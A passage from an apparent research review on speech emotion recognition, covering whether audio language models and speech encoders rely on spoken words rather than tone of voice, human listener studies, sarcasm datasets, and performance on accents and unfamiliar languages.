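| Kimi-Audio (2025) | 42.1% | 72.2% | 28.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 (2025) | 42.6% | 78.0% | 32.0% |

All four models identified emotion much more accurately from the words than from the voice. GPT-audio-mini's score is unfairly low because it failed to process 928 clips, which count as errors. Without those clips, its accuracy on the voice would be about 21%.

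The other three models, Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, must have used the voice to some extent. By Chen and colleagues' counts, "angry" is the most common tone in the test clips whether the words are positive, negative or neutral. A model that used only the sentiment of the words could therefore do no better than answering "angry" every time, which would be right for 1,450 of the 5,879 clips, or 24.7%. The three models scored 11 to 18 percentage points higher than this.

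Two of those models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, had scored close to chance on tone in EMIS when the words named the emotion. Reddit comments probably name emotions less often. Reporting the sentiment of the words separately may also have made it easier for the models to report a different emotion for the voice, but nobody has tested this.

Even so, the models rarely reported a conflict. The next table shows how often they got both judgements right for some of the combinations.

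| Voice | Words | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | GPT-audio-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Negative | 88% | 74% | 88% | 51% |
| Angry | Positive | 2% | 27% | 44% | 0% |
| Angry | Neutral | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Happy | Positive | 16% | 10% | 70% | 52% |
| Happy | Negative | 0% | 1% | 13% | 0% |
| Sad | Negative | 17% | 30% | 16% | 12% |
| Sad | Positive | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
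| Disgusted | Negative | 0% | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Disgusted | Positive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results for angry voices are the most informative because the models could clearly recognise an angry voice when the words were negative. Audio Flamingo 3 was right on 88% of angry clips with negative words, 44% with positive words and 2% with neutral words. When only the words were neutral, the models usually answered "neutral" for both the words and the voice.

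The zeros for disgust are not evidence of a lexical shortcut, because the models were almost never right about disgusted voices with negative words either. The scores also don't distinguish a lexical shortcut from the opposite error, in which the voice distorts the judgement of the words. For example, an answer counts as wrong if the model recognises the angry voice but calls the positive words negative.

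Some of the voices were probably unclear. Three people, including two of the paper's authors, listened to 150 of the test clips, and their majority vote matched the intended tone for 64.6%. Chen and colleagues also set their Whisper-based filter loosely because its classifier made many errors. They kept sad clips that the classifier labelled "neutral", and they kept disgusted clips only if it labelled them "surprised" or "neutral". Many clips may therefore have sounded less emotional than intended.

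### Where the tone gets lost

A model may ignore the voice because its speech encoder doesn't pass on the tone, or because the language model doesn't use what it receives. Chen and colleagues investigated this with linear probes at several depths of three models, all of which begin with a Whisper encoder. One set of probes predicted which of the five tones a clip had, and another predicted the sentiment of its words.

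| Model | Tone, speech encoder | Tone, last layer | Word sentiment, speech encoder | Word sentiment, highest | Word sentiment, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 75.4% | 58.7% | 68.7% | 86.3% | 80.9% |
| Kimi-Audio | 75.6% | 67.5% | 80.4% | 87.9% | 85.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 75.1% | 66.6% | 67.6% | 85.8% | 82.5% |

In all three models, probes detected tone less accurately from the last layer than from the speech encoder, but detected the sentiment of the words more accurately. The encoder therefore isn't the main problem. The 75% may be somewhat too high, because the filter may have favoured clips whose tone is easy to detect from a Whisper encoder. The filter is less likely to explain the decline, since the probes at every depth used the same clips.

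The decline doesn't fully explain the models' poor answers either. In the last layer of Audio Flamingo 3, a linear probe could still identify the tone of 66.6% of clips, but the model's answers were right for only 42.6%. Some of this gap arises because the probe was trained on more than 65,000 labelled clips from the same dataset, while the model had no such training and had to choose from eight emotions rather than five. But the model also seems to have had information about the tone that it didn't use.

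The title of *Represented but Ignored* describes the same kind of gap. The study examines intonation as well as emotion, using recordings of questions and statements with the same or nearly the same wording.

### Conflicts in ordinary recordings

Researchers created the conflicts between words and voice in EMIS and CREMA-ASIS, so the effect could be weaker in recordings not designed to mislead. Jing and Laban tested whether models make more errors on clips with high conflict scores, which they computed automatically by comparing the emotional values of the words with those of the audio.

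Human raters broadly agree with the score. On eNTERFACE'05, two raters judged 15% to 17% of the low-scoring clips to be conflicting, and 85% to 92% of those with a middle or high score. The correlation between the score and the raters' judgements was .65 on eNTERFACE'05, .58 on MELD and .62 on CMU-MOSEI.

The main model in the study was OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5, which Jing and Laban used in June 2026. It is newer than the other models in the tests described here, which date from 2024 and 2025. It answered once from the transcript alone and once from the transcript and recording together. The figures below are odds ratios for a one-standard-deviation increase in the conflict score, adjusted for the correct emotion, clip length and other factors. Values above 1 mean errors were more likely when the conflict score was higher.

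| Dataset | Transcript only | Transcript and recording |
|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE'05 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| MELD | 1.11 (not significant) | 1.15 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 1.22 | 1.20 |

These are small effects. If a model gets 10% of clips wrong, an odds ratio of 1.25 raises its error rate to about 12%.

Jing and Laban conclude from these results that the models use both the words and the audio but have trouble reconciling them. They argue that if the models ignored the audio, a conflict between the words and the voice would cause no more errors with the recording than without it. But conflict went with more errors in all three datasets only when the model had the recording.

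Their figures support this argument only on eNTERFACE'05. There, the model did slightly better on conflicting clips than on others when it had the transcript, and worse when it had the recording. The sentence alone identifies the emotion in that dataset, so the recording must have led the model away from some correct answers. On MELD and CMU-MOSEI, the difference between the two conditions wasn't statistically significant.

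The effect is also fragile. It disappeared on eNTERFACE'05 when the analysis adjusted for fewer factors, and on MELD when a different audio model calculated the score. On CMU-MOSEI, gpt-audio-1.5 gave no usable answer for about one clip in seven, and the effect was no longer significant when those clips counted as errors. Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) and GLM-4-Voice (2024) showed no significant effect on MELD or CMU-MOSEI, although Jing and Laban tested them on smaller samples.

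The share of answers that changed when the models received the recording is more direct evidence that they used it. GLM-4-Voice changed 34% to 38% of its answers on eNTERFACE'05, although its accuracy didn't improve. With one of the two prompts, gpt-audio-1.5's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 90.7% on the same dataset (whose test set has only about 120 clips) but fell from 60.6% to 54.0% on MELD. These models clearly don't ignore the recording, but they may not use it well. The changed answers also may not be due to tone, since adding any second input could make a model's answers less stable.

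In this study, the models always received a written transcript with the recording, which may have led them to rely on the words. Jing and Laban tried giving them only the recording but stopped because GLM-4-Voice didn't return usable answers.

### Telling the model to ignore the words

The simplest remedy would be to tell the model to judge only the voice. Ge and colleagues told models to ignore the text completely and judge the emotion only from the sound. They report that this made no difference to Qwen3-Omni or GPT-4o Audio, but they don't give the scores. In EMIS, Corrêa and colleagues gave the models a similar instruction, and the models still followed the explicit words. They tested no other prompt, so we can't tell whether the models would have done worse without the instruction.

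Jing and Laban compared a prompt that only listed the possible emotions with one that also gave typical cues for each emotion and a rule for resolving conflicts between words and voice. The accuracies below are for eNTERFACE'05 with both the transcript and the recording. The odds ratios compare errors on high-conflict and low-conflict clips without adjustment, so they are larger than the ones above.

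| Model | Accuracy, short prompt | Accuracy, detailed prompt | Odds ratio, short prompt | Odds ratio, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-audio-1.5 | 87.3% | 90.7% | 1.77 | 2.59 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.0% | 63.3% | 1.27 | 2.51 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 62.7% | 72.0% | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The detailed prompt helped two models and hurt the third, and on MELD it lowered gpt-audio-1.5's accuracy from 58.0% to 54.0%. It didn't make any of the three less sensitive to conflict. The odds ratios went up, although the test set was small and the increases could be partly chance. Jing and Laban also cite a study by Billa in which audio language models usually followed text that contradicted the voice, even when told to trust the voice.

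Prompts can therefore change a model's score, sometimes by several points, but there is no good evidence that they can make it rely on the voice. Telling a model to ignore the words can help only if it can recognise the tone without them. On neutrally worded sentences, where there was little to ignore, most of these models still misidentified the tone more than half the time.

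## What do human listeners do with sarcasm, and is using the words a fault?

People can't fully ignore the words either. When psychologists play clips whose words and tone conflict and ask listeners to judge only one, the other still influences their judgment. But listeners usually give the voice much more weight than most of the audio language models did. How much more depends on the emotion, the language, and the listener's age and culture.

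### Judging one cue and ignoring the other

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of printed words, and they slow down when a word names a different colour. Kitayama and Ishii (2002) adapted the task to speech in *Word and voice*. Native speakers of Japanese and of English heard emotional words and judged either the meaning of the word or the emotion in the voice. Listeners who answer more slowly when the two conflict have failed to ignore the one they were not asked to judge.

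Ishii, Kobayashi and Kitayama (2010), in *Interdependence modulates the brain response to word-voice incongruity*, measured how much a conflicting tone of voice slows people's judgements of words. They analysed the answers of 43 young Japanese adults who heard 16 words, such as *arigatai* (grateful) and *zurui* (sly), in both a smooth, round tone and a harsh, constricted one. The participants pressed a button to show whether the meaning was pleasant or unpleasant, and were told to ignore the voice. A conflicting voice delayed their answers by an average of 54 to 103 milliseconds, depending on the group. The delay was longest among men who saw simple drawings of faces before each word. The researchers expected these drawings to make people more attentive to social cues.

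The participants made errors on only 2.5% of trials, and no more often when the voice conflicted with the word. The conflict slowed them down without changing their answers. In EMIS, the audio language models nearly always answered wrongly when the words named an emotion that conflicted with the voice. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the participants were judging the words, not the voice, and had only two answers to choose from.

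Whether listeners find the words or the tone harder to ignore seems to depend partly on culture. In the first study in *Spontaneous Attention to Word Content Versus Emotional Tone*, Americans had more trouble ignoring the words, while Japanese participants had more trouble ignoring the tone. In the second, Tagalog-English bilinguals in the Philippines had more trouble ignoring the tone in both languages, which suggests that the difference comes more from culture than from language.

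How much the words affect listeners also depends on the emotion. Kikutani and Ikemoto (2019), in *Recognizing Emotion from a Speech*, describe three experiments with clips such as a happy voice saying "I'm angry". Conflicting words had almost no effect when the voice was sad, but a noticeable effect when it was happy or angry.

In later experiments, Japanese listeners heard similar sentences in four languages and rated how strongly they agreed that the speaker was expressing anger, happiness or sadness. They relied heavily on the voice in Khmer and Swedish, which they didn't know, and less in Japanese. They also relied heavily on it in English, their second language, although they presumably understood a sentence as simple as "I'm sad". So a listener can understand the words and still give them less weight than a native speaker would.

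### Rating whole sentences

The Test for Rating of Emotions in Speech (T-RES) uses full sentences and also measures how listeners interpret the words and voice together. *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Emotion in Spoken Language* (Ben-David, Gal-Rosenblum and colleagues, 2019) describes how the test works.

1. An actress records sentences whose words are angry, fearful, happy, sad or neutral, in each of the same five tones. The combination of neutral words and a neutral tone is left out, which leaves 24 combinations.
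2. Listeners hear each sentence and rate from 1 to 6 how much they agree that the speaker is angry, for example. They do this separately for anger, fear, sadness and happiness.
3. In one task they rate the sentence as a whole. In another they rate only the words, and in a third only the voice.

Leshem, Icht and colleagues (2020), in *Processing of Emotions in Speech in Forensic Patients With Schizophrenia*, give "I won the lottery today" as an example of happy words and "Red pipes are metallic" as an example of neutral ones. They also explain how to measure whether the voice or the words count for more. Suppose listeners rate whole sentences for anger, and give an average of 4.5 to sad words in an angry voice and 3 to angry words in a sad voice. The difference of 1.5 measures the voice's dominance, which is how much more the angry voice raised the rating than the angry words did.

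In the original study, 80 young native English speakers gave the highest ratings to sentences whose words and voice expressed the same emotion. They couldn't ignore either cue when told to, and the voice affected their ratings more than the words did. Taitelbaum-Swead and colleagues (2022) report the same failure to ignore a cue across several T-RES studies, with more than 180 young listeners in total.

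Ben-David and colleagues repeated the test in Hebrew with 40 younger adults (average age 25) and 40 older adults (average age 70). Neither group could ignore the words or the voice, and the older group did slightly worse. When rating the whole sentence, younger listeners favoured the voice, while older listeners slightly favoured the words.

The test may overstate how much people rely on the voice in everyday life. One professional actress recorded all the Hebrew sentences, and trained raters picked the best example of each tone. *Age-Related Changes in the Perception of Emotions in Speech* notes that the emotions in these recordings differ clearly in average pitch and speaking rate. Emotion is often harder to hear in ordinary speakers' voices, and listeners may then rely more on the words.

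*The Interplay Between Emotional Semantics and Prosody* (Carbone, Filippi and Petrone, 2025) also found that the voice conveyed emotion more effectively than the words. In the study, 77 French listeners rated sentences in which only the words, only the voice or both conveyed anger or happiness, but the words and the voice never conflicted. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which people were more accurate when they judged the voice and ignored the words than when they did the reverse.

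But *Semantics Outperforms Prosody in Emotional Speech Processing* (2024) found the opposite. It notes that earlier results also conflict, and mentions culture, the choice of recordings, the number of possible answers and the task as likely reasons. Culture can't be the whole explanation, because English speakers favoured the words in the Stroop studies and the voice in T-RES. The tasks were very different, since the Stroop studies measured how fast people judged single words and T-RES measured how they rated acted sentences.

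### Why sarcasm takes more than a tone of voice

The researchers created the conflict in these experiments, but in sarcasm the speaker creates it on purpose and expects the listener to notice. A recognisable sarcastic tone would make it easy to notice, but the evidence for one is weak.

In *Recognizing Verbal Irony in Spontaneous Speech*, Bryant and Fox Tree (2002) varied whether people could hear a remark and whether they were given written information about its context. The study found that listeners use both the sound and the context to decide whether a speaker is being ironic.

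In *Is there an Ironic Tone of Voice?*, the same two researchers looked for such a tone by comparing spontaneous ironic remarks from talk radio with matched sincere remarks from the same programmes. The only acoustic difference was in how much the loudness varied, and it appeared only in the most clear-cut examples. The researchers call the idea of an ironic tone of voice oversimplified and misguided.

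Tone of voice can help listeners recognize sarcasm. In one laboratory study, listeners were very accurate at telling ironic compliments and criticisms from literal ones. But a speaker can mark irony with a drawl, a flat voice or exaggerated enthusiasm, and each of these also occurs in sincere speech.

If a friend says "Nice parking" to a driver, the remark is probably a compliment when the car is neatly between the lines and almost certainly sarcastic when it is across two spaces, even if the friend's voice is the same. Shared knowledge matters too. "I can't wait for the opera" means one thing from someone known to love opera and another from someone known to find it boring. A speech emotion recognition system that receives a single clip can't see the situation and doesn't have the knowledge that friends share.

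### Sarcasm from television comedies

MUStARD, a widely used sarcasm dataset, includes the dialogue before each remark to supply some of this context. According to *MuVaC* (2026), MUStARD has 690 scenes from television shows, each with video and a transcript, and an extended version, MUStARD++, has 1,202. Exactly half of the scenes in each dataset are sarcastic.

Besides marking whether a remark is sarcastic, MUStARD++ has labels for sentiment, emotion, valence, arousal and the type of sarcasm, according to *Beyond Isolated Utterances* (2026). The paper also mentions that another team added labels for explicit and implicit sentiment to the original MUStARD, which in principle separates a remark's surface meaning from what it implies.

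Television comedy has several drawbacks as a source:

- Writers scripted the lines and actors delivered them for an audience, so the sarcasm may be more obvious than in ordinary conversation.
- The recordings can include the studio audience. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) enhanced the audio of MUStARD++ and of a Chinese stand-up comedy dataset for this reason. Otherwise a model might respond to laughter that follows a sarcastic line.
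- The same characters recur. MUStARD has one test that mixes characters between training and test data and another that trains on other shows and tests on *Friends*. In the first, a model can learn the voice of a character who is often sarcastic.
- Half of ordinary conversation isn't sarcastic. A system that does well on these datasets could still produce many false alarms elsewhere.

### What the sarcasm scores measure

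*Spoken in Jest, Detected in Earnest* (2025), a review of sarcasm recognition, lists an audio-only system with an F1 of 72% on MUStARD. Systems that combined several kinds of input scored between 74% and 75% on MUStARD or MUStARD++. How good these scores are depends on which version of F1 was used. A program that labels every clip "sarcastic" scores 67% if F1 covers only the sarcastic class, but 33% on macro-F1, which averages the two classes equally.

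*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) reports macro-F1, which makes its scores easier to interpret. The table shows its results for MUStARD++.

| Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Audio (Qwen2-Audio) | 66.8% |
| Video | 64.4% |
| Text and video | 64.6% |
| Text and audio | 70.3% |
| Audio and video | 71.2% |
| Text, audio and video | 73.3% |

Audio alone also did better than text alone on this dataset and on a second one, MCSD. On MCSD, Qwen2-Audio scored 75.3% from audio, slightly higher than a system that used all three inputs, which scored 74.7%.

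Qwen2-Audio's advantage over text-only models could come from the tone, from differences between the models or perhaps from leftover audience noise, so it doesn't show that tone reveals sarcasm better than words do. A recording contains the words as well as the tone, and the paper warns that its comparison doesn't isolate prosody. Qwen2-Audio is also the model that followed explicit words almost every time in EMIS.

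Hand-designed measurements don't solve this problem. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025) describes the audio with 291 numbers, following the method that came with MUStARD++. Only 35 are prosodic, and the other 256 describe the sound's spectrum, which also depends on the words.

That paper also introduces PodSarc, a dataset whose training labels come from GPT-4o with some human checking. Humans labeled the test episodes, which contain 243 sarcastic clips and 504 others, so the majority baseline is 67%. PodSarc doesn't use sitcoms, but if GPT-4o relied on the wording, a model trained on its labels would learn to do the same.

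*MuSaG* (2025) tested nine models on 33 minutes of German television and compared them with human annotators. It concludes that people used the sound and the picture, while the models that could process them relied mainly on the text. This is consistent with the better scores for audio on MUStARD++, because a recording can contain more useful information than its transcript, and a model that receives both can still make little use of the recording.

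None of these scores measures how well a model could recognise sarcasm from the voice alone. To measure that, researchers would need the same sentences spoken both sincerely and sarcastically, recorded without an audience. No model beat the majority baseline on LISTEN's sarcastic clips when given only the recording, but those clips don't provide such pairs either.

### The case for using the words

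If people use the words to judge emotion, it seems odd to call it a fault when a model does the same. Someone who says "my dog died this morning" has given good evidence of sadness, even if their voice is steady. A system that ignored that evidence would be less useful to a helpline.

The words help most when the voice gives little information about the emotion. Pleasant and unpleasant excitement, for example, can sound alike. The fine-tuned encoders that Wagner and colleagues tested predicted valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) much better than an earlier audio system, apparently in part by using the words. Pepino and colleagues also got better results with text and audio together than with either alone.

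Another argument for using the words is that they survive noise better than tone does. A listener who misses a syllable can often guess the word from the rest of the sentence, while traffic noise may hide a slight tremor in the voice entirely. The test by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues offers some support for this, since their system kept much of its valence score even though about a third of the words in the transcripts were wrong.

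But the argument doesn't hold for every kind of bad recording, because which cue survives depends on what the noise removes. The filtered speech that Chi and colleagues used kept much of its melody and rhythm, but a speech recogniser got many of the words wrong. Similarly, we can often hear through a wall that the neighbours are arguing without knowing what about.

### The case against it

The objection is strongest when a company sells a system as detecting tone of voice, because a buyer may already have the transcript and want the information it leaves out.

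Suppose a call centre has a program that reads transcripts and is right 70% of the time about whether callers are pleased or displeased. The manager adds a second system that supposedly judges the voice and is also right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right for 49% of calls and both are wrong for 9%. When they agree, they are right for 49 of every 58 calls, or 84%.

If the second system actually relies on the words, it may agree with the first on every call, and both will be right only 70% of the time. The manager will take their agreement as confirmation, although both systems are using the same evidence. The manager could not detect this from the second system's accuracy.

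Such a system is also least reliable when tone of voice matters most. If a caller says "I'm fine, really" in a strained voice, the transcript program can't detect the strain. Adding the second system doesn't help if it also labels the call "fine".

The comparison with people doesn't fully answer this objection. Human listeners are influenced by words they try to ignore, but the younger listeners in T-RES still gave more weight to the voice. The audio language models in EMIS relied on the words instead and made almost no use of the voice.

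### Three possible correct answers

Both sides have a point because they have different targets in mind. A system might try to recognise what the voice expresses, what listeners perceive or what the speaker feels, and the correct label for a sarcastic sentence can differ between them.

Maria's manager announces that the team has to work through the weekend. "Wonderful, I had nothing planned," she says in a flat voice. Her colleagues think she is angry, but she is sad because she will miss her father's birthday.

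| Target | Who could provide the label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| What the voice expresses | People who hear the tone but can't understand the words | Neutral |
| What listeners perceive | Colleagues who heard the announcement and her reply | Angry |
| What the speaker feels | Maria | Sad |

The word label is "happy", so a system that followed only the words would get all three targets wrong. The words may still be relevant to at least one of them.

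If the target is what the voice expresses, using the words is a fault even when it produces the right answer. The system should give the same label if Maria says "The printer is on the second floor" in the same flat voice. EMIS has this target, because it prompts models to judge only the tone.

Labels for this target are hard to collect because annotators can't ignore the words on request. Researchers can filter the recording until the words are unintelligible, but that also removes part of the voice. They can ask people who don't know the language, but Zhang and Pell (2022), in *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, found that Canadian and Chinese listeners both recognised emotions more accurately in their native language. They can also have an actor speak neutral words, provided the tone really matches the original.

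If the target is what listeners perceive, the system has to use the words. Maria's colleagues think she is angry because "wonderful" doesn't fit her flat voice or the bad news. A system given only the flat voice would output "neutral" and miss the sarcasm. MSP-Podcast mostly has this target, because its labels come from people who heard both the words and the voice. For a model trained on it, using the words to predict valence is consistent with how the labels were made.

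A model can still use the words badly, as the fine-tuned system that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested did with negations. This is a fault if human listeners are the standard, because they understand the whole phrase.

If the target is what the speaker feels, then the words, the voice and the situation are all legitimate evidence, but even together they may not be enough. Nothing in the recording mentions the birthday. Maria could report her own feelings, but she might not want to, and people don't always know exactly what they feel.

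Listeners distinguish between an emotional expression and the feeling behind it. Zhang and Pell had people rate separately how intense an expression was and how intense the speaker's feelings were. Both Canadian and Chinese participants judged the feelings to be at least as intense as the expression, especially for highly aroused negative emotions. A label for how angry someone sounds is therefore not interchangeable with a label for how angry they are, even when the same person provides both.

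What listeners perceive also depends on who they are and how much of the conversation they have heard. Someone who heard only Maria's reply might take it at face value, and an older listener might give the word "wonderful" more weight than a younger one would. Anyone building a system to copy the average listener would have to decide whose judgements to average and how much of the conversation those people should hear first.

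## What happens with new accents and unseen languages?

Japanese listeners who heard Khmer and Swedish relied heavily on the voice, because they didn't know the words. A model that has learned to judge emotion partly from English words may not be able to switch to relying on the voice. If it can't, it should do worse with speakers whose accents make the words hard to recognise, and in languages it wasn't trained on. Researchers have measured several parts of this explanation, but nobody seems to have tested all of it together.

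### What the lexical shortcut predicts

With an unfamiliar accent, the failure would happen as follows.

1. The speaker pronounces words differently from most of the speech in the encoder's pretraining data.
2. The encoder represents some words less clearly, or makes them resemble other words.
3. The emotion head has learned that the pattern for "wonderful" goes with pleasant ratings, but it doesn't receive that pattern, or it receives the pattern of a different word.
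4. The predicted valence moves towards the average or in the wrong direction.

A French speaker who drops the "h" in "I hate this" may seem to say "I ate this", which removes the strongest evidence of displeasure for a model that relies on words.

In an unseen language, the model recognizes almost none of the words and can use only the voice. A few words may also mislead it. For example, German "Gift" sounds like English "gift" but means poison, so a model trained on English could rate a warning as pleasant.

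A fall in accuracy on a new accent or language wouldn't confirm that the model relies on words it can no longer recognize. Accents and languages also differ in rhythm and intonation, which could confuse a model that uses only the voice. But if unrecognized words are the cause, accuracy should fall on clips whose emotional words match the tone, stay the same on clips with neutral words, and rise on incongruent clips, where the words and tone conflict. For example, when a speaker says "I hate you" in a cheerful, teasing voice, a model that doesn't recognize the word "hate" is more likely to label the clip "happy".

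An accent could have only a small effect on accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 80% of clips when it recognises the key word and on 50% when it doesn't, and it recognises the key word in 95% of native clips but only 80% of accented ones. Its accuracy is .95 × .8 + .05 × .5 = 78.5% for native speakers and .8 × .8 + .2 × .5 = 74% for accented ones. The 15-point drop in word recognition lowers emotion accuracy by only 4.5 points, and a study would need about 1,400 clips per group to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

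### Speech recognisers do make more errors on some accents

Most of the evidence for the early steps comes from speech recognition. The usual measure is word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) compares recent recognisers on 14 English accents. For several recognisers, the error rate is more than ten percentage points higher on the hardest accent than on the easiest. Singaporean, Chinese, Scottish and Indian English were consistently harder, while Australian and general American English tended to be easier.

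More accurate recognisers don't necessarily perform more evenly across accents. In the same benchmark, Parakeet V3 had a lower average error rate than Canary-1B (9.2% against 11.2%) but a larger relative gap between its best and worst accents (48% against 26%). *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) found a similar pattern in three versions of Whisper, where the error rate on the worst accent was 3.23 times that on the best for the smallest version, 3.15 times for the next and 5.34 times for large-v3. *Connecting the Dots* (2026), which covers recognisers from Deepspeech to recent systems, also describes the gap between mainstream American English and minority varieties as enduring.

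These figures don't carry over directly to emotion classifiers. Whisper's large-v3 did worse mainly because, when transcribing Indian-accented speech, it added words that nobody had spoken. Most emotion classifiers built on Whisper discard the decoder, which is the part that writes the words. The encoder may have represented the speech better than the transcripts suggest.

*Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on transcripts. It tested a language-identification model on three collections of non-native English speech. The model labelled 93% of the clips in one collection as English, but only 57% in another and 14% in Svarah, a collection of Indian English. Most of its wrong answers were the speaker's native language or a related one, such as Punjabi or Telugu for Hindi-accented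 English. Whisper also assigned the lowest probabilities to the collections on which this model was least accurate. A speech model can therefore mistake a strong accent for another language, and the two predicted failures may differ only in degree.

### Transcription errors and emotion

The later steps of the chain depend on the assumption that a badly recognised word leads to a wrong emotion. The evidence for this is mixed, and most of it comes from systems that read transcripts. Using Whisper's transcripts instead of human ones made no difference to Pešán and colleagues' text classifier on IEMOCAP, but it seems to have lowered the score of Combei's text system on MELD by about nine points. *ASR and Emotional Speech* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which automatic transcripts lowered performance by less than 3%, and another in which giving less weight to words recognised with low confidence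 raised accuracy by about 4%.

Word error rate is a poor guide to the damage because it counts all words equally. If a recogniser gets one word wrong in "I am so happy about this", the error rate is 17% whichever word it is. Getting "about" wrong hardly matters, but turning "happy" into "heavy" removes the emotion from the transcript.

Li found that transcription errors follow systematic patterns linked to the type of word and the emotion expressed. Strong emotion can distort pronunciation, so a speech recogniser may fail on the clips where the words would be most useful. Li also developed two methods of correcting the transcripts, and both improved emotion recognition. This is good evidence that transcription errors can cause errors in emotion recognition, at least in systems that use transcripts.

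Adding audio can reduce the harm from transcription errors because the system can still use the voice. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Transcripts* (2024) applies this idea in a system that first corrects the transcript and then adjusts how much it relies on text and audio. A dedicated classifier that receives only audio doesn't produce a transcript, so none of these figures applies to it directly. It could be more robust, because the encoder's vectors may still contain usable information about a word that a recogniser gets wrong.

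### A test suite for accents

Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, tested emotion models on accents directly. They applied a suite of 2,029 tests to eleven dedicated classifiers trained on MSP-Podcast. A model passes or fails each test according to a fixed limit.

The accent test uses the Speech Accent Archive, in which every speaker reads the same English paragraph. Derington and colleagues used recordings of five women and five men for each of 31 accents, including native English. For valence, arousal and dominance, they compared the average prediction for each accent with the average across all accents. A model fails if the difference is .075 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. It can also fail if the spread of its predictions differs too much.

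The limits came from simulations in which a program made random predictions 1,000 times for 30 groups of 60 clips. The largest difference that arose by chance became the reference for the limit. But real clips from ten speakers aren't independent the way random numbers are. If two of the ten Vietnamese speakers read in an unusually bored voice, a model could fail the test for Vietnamese accents even though it judged both speakers correctly.

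Having every speaker read the same paragraph means that differences in wording can't explain differences in a model's ratings, but it also means the test can barely detect the lexical shortcut. The paragraph is a request to fetch some shopping and contains few emotional words, so a model that misrecognised half of it would lose little evidence about emotion. The recordings also have no emotion labels, so the test can show that a model rates some accents as less pleasant, but not that it makes more mistakes on them.

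The paper reports the accent results as an average over all eleven models, so it doesn't show which models failed on accents. The fairness tests cover accent, language, word sentiment, pitch and sex. Every model passed at least 88% of them for each of arousal, valence, dominance and emotion categories, and no model completely failed any one kind of test.

A model can have a high pass rate and still predict valence poorly. A program that gave every clip a valence of .5 would pass all the accent tests, because its average would be the same for every group. The model with the best fairness results, axlstm, passed every test for valence but predicted valence least accurately of the eleven models, with an average CCC of .14.

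### Which models follow English words

The same suite measures more directly how much models rely on words. Derington and colleagues translated the template sentences used by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues into seven other languages and generated them with speech synthesisers in a neutral voice. The table shows how far negative and positive English wording moved the average predicted valence.

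| Model | Languages in pretraining | Average valence CCC | Shift, negative words | Shift, positive words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | English | .51 | −.12 | +.13 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, varied recordings | English | .50 | −.12 | +.13 |
| HuBERT large | English | .49 | −.12 | +.12 |
| data2vec | English | .47 | −.15 | +.16 |
| HuBERT base | English | .40 | −.09 | +.11 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | English | .37 | −.03 | +.05 |
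| wav2vec 2.0 large, parliamentary speech | 23 | .36 | −.02 | +.02 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, audiobooks | English | .32 | .00 | .00 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, XLS-R | 128 | .30 | .00 | .00 |
| CNN14 | No pretraining | .18 | −.01 | .00 |
| axlstm | More than 80 | .14 | −.01 | +.01 |

The four models that responded most to the words also predicted valence best on real English speech. Developers who choose a model by its score on an English benchmark will therefore tend to choose one that uses English words, and its accuracy could drop the most on speech without those words.

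Derington and colleagues suggest that pretraining on several languages makes a model less able to learn from the words. The two multilingual versions of wav2vec 2.0 fit this, but the version pretrained only on English audiobooks didn't respond to the words at all. data2vec was pretrained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks and responded more than any other model, so the language of the pretraining data can't be the only reason the models differ.

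In three of the models (data2vec, HuBERT large and the wav2vec 2.0 version trained on varied recordings), the words also influenced predictions of arousal and dominance. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had found no such effect in a similar wav2vec 2.0 model, so arousal may be a less reliable control than their results suggested.

The pass rates for the sentiment tests don't measure reliance on words, because the tests only require that words have the same influence in every language. Suppose positive wording raises a model's valence predictions by .16 in English and has no effect in the other seven languages. The average shift is .02. English differs from the average by .14, which is above the limit of .025, but each of the other languages differs by only .02. The model therefore passes in seven of eight languages, even though it has learned to use English words.

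The suite's separate language test compares predictions on 2,000 clips each in German, English, Spanish, French, Italian and Mandarin from Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. data2vec failed more of the fairness tests than any other model, especially the language tests. It also responded most to English words, so these failures are what we would expect if it relied on the shortcut. But the clips in each language come from different people who said different things, and nobody labelled their emotions. audEERING's *Method Tests*, the suite's documentation, states that perceived emotion depends on language and culture, so predictions that differ somewhat between languages may be correct.

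No published study seems to have isolated the lexical shortcut as the cause of emotion errors on accented speech. Accents make words harder to recognize, and some classifiers use words to identify emotion, so accents could cause errors this way, but that remains a prediction.

### People and models in a foreign language

For unseen languages, there is at least a direct comparison between models and people. In *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, Geng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested six native Chinese speakers who had never learned German and six native German speakers who had never learned Chinese. Each person heard 48 clips per language and labelled each clip as angry, happy, neutral or sad. The Chinese clips came from ESD and the German ones from PAVOQUE, which was recorded by one professional actor.

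The team also froze two wav2vec 2.0 encoders, one pretrained on Chinese and one on German, and trained a small classifier on top of each with 1,600 emotion-labeled clips. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy, with chance at 25%.

| Listener or model | Chinese clips | German clips |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese listeners | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| German listeners | 82.6% | 91.7% |
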